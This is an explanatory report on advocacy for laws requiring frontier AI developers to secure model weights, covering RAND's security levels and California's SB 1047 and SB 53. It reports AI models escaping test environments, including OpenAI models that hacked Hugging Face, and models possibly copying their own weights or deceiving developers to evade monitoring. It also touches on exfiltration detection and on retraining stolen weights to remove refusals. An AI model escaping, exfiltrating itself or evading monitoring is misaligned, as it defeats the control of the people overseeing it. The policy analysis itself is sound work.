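# Campaigns to make security at frontier AI developers a legal requirement

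## What security laws for AI developers are meant to achieve

Security laws for AI developers require the companies that train the most powerful AI models to protect those models from theft and tampering. Since 2024, advocacy groups with philanthropic funding have campaigned for such laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, and at the federal level in the United States. The campaigns focus on frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the general-purpose models that require the most computing power. Campaigners most want these companies to protect each model's weights, which are stored as a very large file of numbers.

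### Model weights and the ways to steal them

A modern AI model is a long chain of calculations, and each weight is a number that sets how much one piece of data influences the next step. Nee describes in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* how training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors, until their final values hold the patterns and facts the model has learned.

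Producing a model's weights costs far more than using them. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation in California, gives figures in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report whose vocabulary much of the later debate has borrowed. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief who has the weights avoids the cost of training and needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of its calculations. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and an expert might be able to work it out from them.

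Some developers publish their model weights for anyone to download. Guarding a copy of such an "open-weight" model is pointless, so the security question concerns closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. RAND identified 38 ways to obtain those weights and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them.

Outside hackers can exploit a software flaw, trick an employee out of a password or take over a device with a $180 USB cable. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), intruders got into OpenAI's internal messaging in early 2023 and took details of how the company designs its technology, though apparently no training data or algorithms.

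Insiders are better placed than outsiders to steal model weights, and a rival or a foreign state can bribe or blackmail an employee or get its own candidate hired. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, but they disagreed sharply about the remedy. Some thought that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

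Attackers can also get in through suppliers, because a developer depends on other companies' hardware, code and contractors. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used access Anthropic had given to a contractor to reach the company's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. The group was able to use the model, which is less serious than obtaining its weights.

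A newer worry is that a capable model might copy its own weights to a machine outside the company, since models now operate computers by themselves. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) class this as a form of insider threat and note that the defences against it largely overlap with those against spies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked another AI company, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, Associated Press). In *AISN #78*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe escapes from internal testing by Anthropic's models as well. Breaking out of a test is different from stealing weights, but a model that can do it probably has much of the skill that stealing them would require.

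A rival can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, the rival asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens this way since at least late 2024. RAND includes distillation in its list of 38 attack vectors, but securing the weights does little to prevent it because the attacker only has to pass for a customer.

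The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing the weights of a leading closed model as of December 2025. RAND counted one or perhaps two permanent leaks of models that ranked among the best of their day, and pointed to a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The lack of a known theft is limited evidence that none has happened, because most intrusions by states go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of RAND's national security interviewees also said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. Estimates of the danger therefore rest much more on expert judgement than on a record of cases.

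### Who else a theft would hurt

A developer already has a commercial reason to protect a product that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The case for a law rests mainly on the harm that a theft could do to others.

The argument for a law starts from what a thief could do with a model's weights. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and watch for customers who try to get around the refusals. Someone who holds the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing and use it unmonitored. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that such a person would face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that give companies a reason to act responsibly, and that nobody can recall weights once they are in circulation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that thieves could redistribute an unrestricted model at scale, and that a rival state that stole the weights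 could erase a technological lead that may be years long. Losing that lead would mainly harm one country, though it would also harm the world to the extent that it made a race between states more reckless.

The company alone pays for the protection, but people outside it would bear much of the damage, so it has a reason to buy less protection than the public would want.

A serious objection is that stealing a model may give the thief a head start of only some months, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Preventing the theft would give the rest of the world the same number of months to prepare. How much that time is worth depends on what the newest models can do. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* reports that US officials have revealed that both companies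 developed software able to break certain encryption standards that protect financial systems and national security information. Preventing a few months' head start with that capability seems well worthwhile.

### RAND's five security levels

The protection a developer needs depends on who is attacking. In 2024 RAND therefore sorted attackers into five grades, drawing on 32 expert interviews, and defined a security level (SL) for each. Every level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

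| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, a log of who had access |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of security |
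| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The top two levels are meant to defend against advanced persistent threats, which are attackers with great skill and resources, typically states, that pursue a target over a long period. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" its attacker, but is more cautious about SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed to" do so.

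SL4, for example, limits outgoing data. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so a thief who can send out only a little at a time needs longer and is more likely to be caught. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) builds on this idea with a scheme that checks a model's outputs for hidden data. The scheme is meant to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years, and so help a developer move from SL3 to SL4.

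A law based only on the scale would cover the theft and copying of weights but not tampering, such as planting a hidden flaw in a model. RAND offered the levels for information, as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

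Since 2024 RAND has extended the scale more than it has revised it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adds five parallel levels for research know-how, which can leak in a brief conversation. The largest change is in RAND's view of whether SL5 is feasible. In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that companies can now build SL5 facilities with proven technology if the facilities only run models that are already trained. Such a facility would have fixed software and limited outside connections, so it would suit a defence ministry better than a company running a public chatbot.

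Outside RAND, Thiergart and colleagues have begun to turn SL5 into a detailed standard. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that includes security engineers from frontier developers. They describe an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, with several years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. They aim to make SL5 attainable by 2028 or 2029, and their first draft, from March 2026, concentrates on buildings, hardware and other things that take years to prepare. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who led the original RAND study, proposes a national effort towards the same goal.

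The leading developers are some way from it. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, as Mehta relays. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two unnamed people. That would be thin support by itself, but Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, gave the same judgement on the record, and Anthropic had conceded in August that its measures would not stop sophisticated insiders or advanced state hackers. Rosen also said that to do better, a company would have to cut systems off from outside networks and restrict its own employees' access, which could slow the development of its models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, concluded, as the advocacy groups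 do, that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

### Four kinds of legal duty

To require security, legislators can choose among at least four very different duties, or combine them. None of the sample sentences below comes from a real statute.

The most demanding duty is to protect the weights to a stated standard: *A frontier developer shall protect its model weights at Security Level 4 or higher.* The legislator decides how much security is enough, and an inspector can find a violation before any weights are stolen. The weakness, which RAND saw in prescriptive frameworks generally, is that people attend to the list and neglect the particular needs of their own system.

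A law could require a frontier developer to take "reasonable measures to prevent the theft of its model weights" without specifying how much protection is enough. A regulator or court then has to decide what is reasonable, often after something has gone wrong, and will probably look at what comparable companies do. If all the leading developers are at SL3, the regulator or court may well accept SL3 as reasonable.

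A law can also let frontier developers set their own standard by requiring each one to publish a plan for securing its model weights and to follow it. The plan is usually part of a frontier AI framework, the document in which a developer states how it manages catastrophic risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies of this type and identifies weight security as a common element. The law makes a developer's commitments enforceable, but requires no more security than the developer has promised.

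The last requirement is a duty to report breaches: *A frontier developer shall inform the attorney general within ten days of learning that someone has taken its model weights.* Laws usually call an event that must be reported a "critical safety incident", but they define the term differently. A report comes too late to protect the stolen weights, but it may help other companies defend themselves, and the prospect of having to report a breach may lead a developer to spend more on security.

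These duties can have very different results in the same case. Suppose a company keeps its weights at SL3 and a foreign intelligence service copies them. Under the first sample sentence, the company was breaking the law before the theft. Under the "reasonable measures" sentence, it might win in court by showing that its competitors' security was no better. If it only had to follow its own plan, it would be at fault only if the plan promised more than SL3 or its staff ignored the plan. Under the reporting sentence, it would comply by reporting the theft on time. A legislator can add a third-party audit to any of these duties, which makes violations more likely to be noticed but doesn't change how strict the duty is.

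### From a grant to security spending

For a philanthropic funder who wants frontier models to be harder to steal, a campaign for a law is an indirect purchase. It pays off through four steps:

1. The grant pays for advocacy.
2. The advocacy produces a law.
3. The law keeps a binding security duty through all the amendments.
4. The duty causes additional spending, meaning security spending that a developer makes because of the law and would not have made without it.

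The following sections test each step, any of which can fail. Other donors might have paid for the same campaign, or the law might have passed without it. Legislators might drop the security duty to get the rest of the bill passed. A developer might already be doing everything the duty requires, in which case the law would change little besides its paperwork. If each of the four steps had an independent 50% chance of success, all four would succeed only one time in sixteen. These odds are illustrative, and a funder might gladly accept them, since a modest grant could influence how a very large security budget is spent.

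Donors can also fund security in other ways. Donations paid for RAND's 2024 study, for example, and developers can use its security levels even if no law mentions them.

Spending more on security does not necessarily make a developer more secure. RAND stresses that investment against one kind of attack does not make up for gaps elsewhere. A company can spend heavily on software defences and still have its model weights stolen by a bribed engineer. The effect of a security law therefore depends on where developers spend money as well as how much they spend.

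## California's SB 1047: a direct duty to secure models, vetoed in 2024

In August 2024 the California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the developers of the largest AI models to secure them. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco had introduced the bill in February, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill still shows how strong a security duty one legislature was willing to pass, which gives a baseline for judging the state laws that followed.

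### The duty in the final text

The security duty is in section 22603(a)(1) of the final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to put in place "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. The protections had to be appropriate to the model's risks, expressly including those from advanced persistent threats and "other sophisticated actors".

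This was a broad version of the "reasonable measures" duty. Administrative protections are rules about people, such as who may have access to the weights. The bill's definition of an advanced persistent threat covered attackers who use physical means and deception as well as hacking, so a developer could hardly have ignored the risk of a bribed engineer or a planted job applicant. The duty extended to every copy and modified version under the developer's control. It also covered tampering, which RAND's security levels leave out. It applied before training, so a company had to have its defences in place before it started.

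The bill defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost above $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) noted that the most advanced models of June 2024 had used roughly a tenth of that computing power, so Wiener and his allies were writing rules for the next generation of models. A company that further trained a covered model would have become responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation counts, while the dollar amounts would have risen only with inflation.

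Several other duties supported the security clause. The developer had to be able to shut a model down promptly, which meant stopping its training and every copy the developer controlled. This would not have helped after a theft, because the thief's copy would run on someone else's machines. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining in detail how it would meet each obligation, follow it, publish a redacted version and show the attorney general the full one on request. Every year its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a statement of compliance.

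From 1 January 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor each year to check its compliance with all of section 22603, including the security clause. The auditor would have seen unredacted material, listed any violations and assessed the company's internal controls, and the public would have received a redacted report. The bill gave the state no inspectors of its own, so the main check on a developer's security would have come from a firm that the developer chose and paid. Binding state rules for these audits were not due until January 2027, and until then auditors would have had only their profession's best practices to follow.

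The bill would have required developers to report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had occurred. Safety incidents included the theft, escape or inadvertent release of model weights, and unauthorised access to them, but only if the event "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. Most thefts of a frontier model would probably have met that test, though a company could have argued that theft by a rival that only wanted a cheaper chatbot did not increase the risk of such harm.

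The attorney general could have sued for a court order, damages and a civil penalty. The penalty would have been capped at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for a later one. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the caps would have been $20 million and $60 million. The penalty would have applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or had posed an imminent threat to public safety. If weights count as property, a theft caused by poor security would have qualified. Poor security that nobody had yet exploited would usually have led to a court order at most. The attorney general might have learned of such a weakness from the audit or from an employee, since the bill barred developers from punishing staff who reported violations.

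### Three sponsors and what they wanted

Three advocacy groups with rather different aims sponsored the bill, which in California means they formally backed it and worked with its author (a later section covers their funding).

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund wanted rules against catastrophic risk, and told legislators that the next generation of models might have dangerous new abilities. Its parent organisation had coordinated the 2023 statement in which hundreds of experts and executives compared AI's dangers to pandemics and nuclear war. Encode Justice, a youth organisation, asked for testing before release, cybersecurity, limits on harmful uses and continued monitoring. Of the sponsors' letters that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) quoted in its April analysis of the bill, only Encode Justice's named cybersecurity, calling for "tight security measures" to block hackers.

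Economic Security California Action objected that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to computing power and large models. It wanted cloud companies and developers to publish their prices and treat customers equally. The legislature removed those pricing rules from the bill in August but kept a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, which would take effect only if a later budget funded it.

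Security was one of several requirements in the bill, and apparently not the one its sponsors talked about most. It may have needed little advocacy. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had promised the White House that they would invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect unreleased weights. The Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that the companies the bill would regulate had already committed to similar safeguards. The campaign likewise reassured readers on its website, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that many frontier developers were already taking many of the bill's precautions, such as testing and written protocols.

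That was a good argument for passing the bill, but it also implies that the bill would have caused less additional spending. Wiener answered for the sponsors' side in their joint release on the day of the veto, saying that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public" (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). The 2023 promise was also so loose that a company could keep it by investing almost any amount.

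### How the duty changed between February and September

The first version of Wiener's bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024), contained a security clause. Legislators amended the bill ten times before passing it, and some of the amendments strengthened the clause.

| | First version, 7 February | Assembly committee version, 18 June | Final text |
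|---|---|---|---|
| Which covered models the developer had to secure | Those it could not show to lack hazardous capabilities | All | All |
| Does the clause name theft of weights? | Yes | No | No |
| Standard of protection | Appropriate to the risks | Appropriate to the risks | Reasonable, and appropriate to the risks |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate", no date | Certificate needed before release, from 2028 | Every year, from 2026 |
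| When a civil penalty was possible | After any violation | After any violation | After harm, theft or an imminent threat |

The largest gain for security came in June, when the Assembly committee removed an exemption from the bill. Under the February text, a developer did not have to secure a planned model if it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that nobody could make that judgement about a model that did not exist yet. The committee agreed that the arrangement was confusing, and removing the exemption brought every covered model under the security duty.

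The same committee deleted a passage that expressly required developers to prevent the theft, misuse, accidental release or escape of the weights. The deletion probably made little difference, because theft nearly always involves unauthorised access, which the clause still covered. But the old wording better covered an employee who was allowed to handle the weights and published them by mistake, or a model that copied its own weights out of the company. The definition of a reportable incident kept the same list, so a developer would still have had to report either event if it raised the risk of a critical harm.

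In April the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, urged the legislature to make outside audits compulsory, because large technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". The Senate Judiciary Committee suggested much the same to Wiener. The June version required a certificate from an accredited auditor before a developer could use or release a model, starting in 2028. The final text moved audits up to 2026 but dropped the certificate. A company could therefore have released a model even after an auditor reported that its security broke the law, while the attorney general decided what to do.

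The security clause gained the word "reasonable" between the June version of the bill and the August text that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Guide to SB 1047*. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supported the bill, credits many of the August amendments as a group to Anthropic, which had offered its support on condition that the legislature changed the bill. Those amendments also limited civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk and dropped the Frontier Model Division, a planned state office to oversee developers. The bill originally required developers to implement all relevant official guidance and industry best practice, but the final text only required them to consider it.

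### Could any company have complied?

While the bill was on its way to Newsom's desk, a post on an effective altruism forum, *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, objected to the security clause on the grounds that nobody can keep a patient and dedicated attacker out of a network, because every network depends on software and people, and attackers can exploit both. The post cited the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which even heavily fortified networks had been breached. On this view, the bill would have punished companies for failing to do something impossible.

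The post added that a developer would have to answer for weaknesses at suppliers it did not control. It also argued that the compulsory auditor would give attackers another way in, since employees tend to open attachments from their own auditor. Meanwhile, it said, security companies whose products had failed would escape responsibility because their standard contracts disclaim it. The writer wanted the federal government to regulate software vendors before anyone regulated AI developers.

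The premise about attackers is largely right, at least for the strongest of them. RAND judged in the same year that SL5, protection against the most capable states, was not yet possible. But that doesn't mean nobody could have obeyed the law. Readers of the post replied that the clause required a company to put suitable protections in place, and that it would be fined for lacking them, whether or not anyone broke in. The post quoted a superseded version of the bill that lacked the word "reasonable", which would have strengthened their case.

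The addition of "reasonable" makes their reply considerably stronger. A duty to take measures "appropriate in light of the risks" has no obvious upper limit. If a stolen model could help someone kill thousands of people, the appropriate level of protection might well be one that no company can reach. "Reasonable" limits the duty to what a careful company could do. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about the standard of reasonable care used elsewhere in the bill, under which developers need not "fully prevent all harms".

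The post's stronger argument was that an investigation after a break-in would almost certainly blame the developer, whatever the standard said. The bill's final text partly supports this, because the percentage penalty would mostly have been available only after something had gone wrong. A court would then have been judging the defences of a company whose weights had just been stolen, and any gap the thief had used would have looked careless. The bill offered some protection against hindsight by requiring courts, when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, to consider the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had managed its risks. A company that followed its protocol and matched its competitors would have had a good defence even after a successful attack by a foreign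 intelligence service.

One reader replied that large companies can negotiate their own contracts with suppliers and buy insurance, and that insurers would insist on better security or charge more. The writer doubted that customers had that much bargaining power, because the security company CrowdStrike had relied on a contractual cap on its liability after its faulty software caused worldwide disruption that year. If the reader was right about insurers, they would have given developers a reason to spend more on security even if the attorney general never brought a case.

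The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, objected more broadly, calling the requirements of the bill as a whole "vague and impractical, if not technically infeasible". In the security clause, the word "reasonable" made the duty feasible but also made it vaguer. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee had warned in April that the bill relied on reasonableness in so many places that it might be hard to interpret, and they asked for concrete benchmarks.

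The legislature could have met both complaints by specifying the level of attacker that a developer had to withstand, as RAND's scale does. Instead, it left the details to a state agency, which was to issue annual guidance from 2027. Developers would have had to consider this guidance but not follow it, and until it appeared, compliance would probably have depended mostly on how a developer compared with its competitors. The more serious worry is therefore that the clause might have required too little. It mentioned advanced persistent threats, but a company that could not stop one might still have complied if its competitors could not either.

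### The votes and the veto

The Senate approved an early version of the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the final text by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to it by 30 to 9 the next day, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, although all three had promised in 2023 to protect their model weights. Anthropic concluded after the August amendments that the bill was good on balance, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, praised it. The sponsors also counted more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies among their supporters. Trade associations opposing the bill included TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce. In the passages that the two legislative committees quoted from opponents' letters, opponents objected to the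 shutdown requirement, the judgements developers had to make before training, and developers' liability for what other people did with a model. They did not single out the security clause in those passages.

Newsom did not object to it either. In his veto message, he complained mainly about the bill's scope. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security" about whether AI was under control, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted regulation that was based on evidence and could keep pace with the technology. Wiener summed up the message as saying that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far", and added that he would have welcomed the governor's comments while the bill could still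 be amended.

Newsom's complaint about small models applies to the security clause in one sense, since developers had no duty to protect models below the thresholds. But that would be a reason to extend the duty to more companies. The clause failed because it was part of a bill that Newsom vetoed for other reasons. Any donor who funds advocacy for a security requirement within a larger bill takes the same risk. In 2025, Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53.

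## California's SB 53: publish a security plan and follow it

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. It took effect in January 2026. After the veto, he convened a group of researchers to advise on rules for frontier models, and Wiener shaped the new bill to carry out their recommendations. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, called the law the product of a year-long rethink of California's policy. SB 1047 would have required reasonable protections for model weights, while SB 53 lets each company write its own security plan and then requires the company to follow it.

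### What the plan must contain

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The requirement is in section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code, and the full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws.

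The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters. The seventh is its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by insiders or outsiders. Other items also bear on security, including how the company uses recognised standards and outside assessors, and how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight.

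None of the ten items sets a minimum level of security. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. They must also describe their approach to using third parties for assessments, but, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out, the law does not directly require them to use any.

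SB 53 holds each developer to the wording of its own plan. Suppose one developer promises that two people will approve every request for access to its weights, while another promises "industry-standard protections". If both let a contractor in without a second approval, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. The attorney general could seek a penalty from the first developer even if the contractor did no harm. In that respect SB 53 is stricter than the final text of SB 1047, which mostly reserved penalties for cases of harm or imminent danger.

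A company can also change its framework, even to lower its standard of security, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. It must review the framework at least once a year.

The law separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. A company that knew its staff were ignoring the security plan and publicly claimed otherwise would therefore commit two violations. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

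The act does not define "unreleased", so it is somewhat unclear which weights the clause covers. The word most naturally means weights the developer has not published, which would include those of a model that customers can use only through a chatbot. A company might argue that a model already on sale has been released. That reading would exclude many of the models most worth stealing, and a court would probably resist it. Under either reading, the clause does not cover weights that the developer has published for download.

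### Who can tell whether a company follows its plan

A detailed public account of a company's defences would help attackers, so SB 53 allows redactions. A developer may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must say what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

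The right to redact is sensible, but it makes the security clause the hardest part of a framework for outsiders to check. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have obtained the unredacted protocol on request. SB 53 has no such provision, so the attorney general would presumably need a subpoena. A company can also avoid the need to redact by keeping its detailed security rules in an internal policy and putting only a general description in the framework, which is the document it has a duty to follow.

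That leaves employees as the most likely source of evidence. The act protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. In a retaliation case, once the employee has shown that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update their directors on its use every quarter.

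SB 53's whistleblower protections probably cover an engineer who guards the model weights, but they exclude many of the engineer's colleagues. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments for narrowing who is eligible. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law. It gives less help to someone who thinks the company's published plan is dangerously weak, because a weak plan is not a violation.

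The legislature also removed contractors from the new protections. Contractors may see security failings that employees miss, and a group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026.

### A theft that nobody has to report

SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. A theft of model weights that has hurt nobody does not qualify, even if a foreign intelligence service bribed an engineer and copied the weights of a company's best model.

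The definition covers four kinds of event. The first is unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or theft, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The third is loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

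*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) observes that only the deception branch can make an event reportable before anyone suffers harm. Oddly, a company might well have to report that its model had tricked it and copied its own weights to an outside server, but it would not have to report a spy doing the same thing.

A shorter deadline applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury: the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This doesn't cover a theft that hasn't led to injury, because such a theft isn't a critical safety incident. If the thief later used the model to injure someone, the company would have to report the theft, but only once it discovered the connection. A company has little chance of discovering what a foreign state does with a model on the state's own computers.

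The company in this example could still face a penalty if the engineer had access that its framework ruled out, or if the company made misleading statements afterwards. But the attorney general would first have to learn of the theft. SB 1047 would have required the company to report the theft within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

### What the legislature cut in 2025

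Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53. The Secure AI Project, another advocacy group, was the third sponsor. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless the legislature amended it.

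The Senate passed an early version by 37 votes to none. Legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns" by 11 September, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed it again. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

| | Earlier draft | Final text |
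|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Compulsory from 2030 | None |
| Critical safety incidents | Some categories did not require actual harm | Those categories require harm |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for risk |
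| Risk assessments of models used internally | Public | Confidential summaries to the emergency office |

The committee did not name the incident categories that changed, but the theft of weights was very probably one of them, since the final text counts a theft only if it results in death or injury. That change removed the most direct way for the state to learn of a theft. Losing the audits may matter more in the long run, because auditors could have read the redacted passages and compared them with what the company's staff did. The audits would not have started until 2030, however, so no checks have been lost yet.

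In return for philanthropic funding, the campaign delivered a law with a binding security duty. But each developer decides how demanding that duty is, and the only outside check on it was removed from the bill a few weeks before Newsom signed.

### Disclosure or required standards

Newsom's working group set out the approach behind the law in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) and summarised it as "trust but verify". The group wanted rules that reduce material risks while considering the value of innovation.

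*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California should implement the law, gives a fuller defence. It argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, but that waiting for better evidence may leave the public exposed. Disclosure is meant to ease this dilemma. The companies have much of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own precautions, requires them to publish what they do, and uses the evidence to write better rules later.

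This argument is somewhat persuasive for security. RAND's experts disagreed about what it takes to stop the strongest attackers, and a checklist written into law in 2025 would probably have included little about models that hack their way out of a test environment. The legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, though not consistently. Making an existing practice compulsory was a modest request, which helps explain why the bill passed and suggests that the law by itself caused little additional spending.

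The main objection to SB 53 is that it relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI also quotes Newsom's own assessment that the bill "does a little, not enough".

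Disclosure is a particularly weak way to protect model weights. If a company publishes safety test results, outside researchers can often check them against the released model. But they cannot test who has access to a server, and the company may lawfully redact the details.

The law also gives companies an incentive to promise less, because it punishes broken promises but not weak ones. Fear of embarrassment may limit this, since a developer that weakens its framework has to publish a justification. But that works only if readers can recognise that the new version is weaker, and with security measures they often can't.

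Required standards have drawbacks too, and the disagreement among RAND's experts is a good reason not to write SL5 into a statute. But the state could require audits without setting a level of security. An auditor would check whether the company followed its unredacted plan. That would fit "trust but verify" better than SB 53 does.

### The law's first year

The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, and large developers send it confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. Both are exempt from California's public records law, and the office's first annual anonymised account of incidents is not due until 2027. The public therefore has little way of knowing how many reports developers have filed or what the office has done with them.

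In one decision that became public, the state said that the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Wiener said that choosing the narrower SB 53 over SB 1047 was a mistake. OpenAI itself disclosed the hack. Similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

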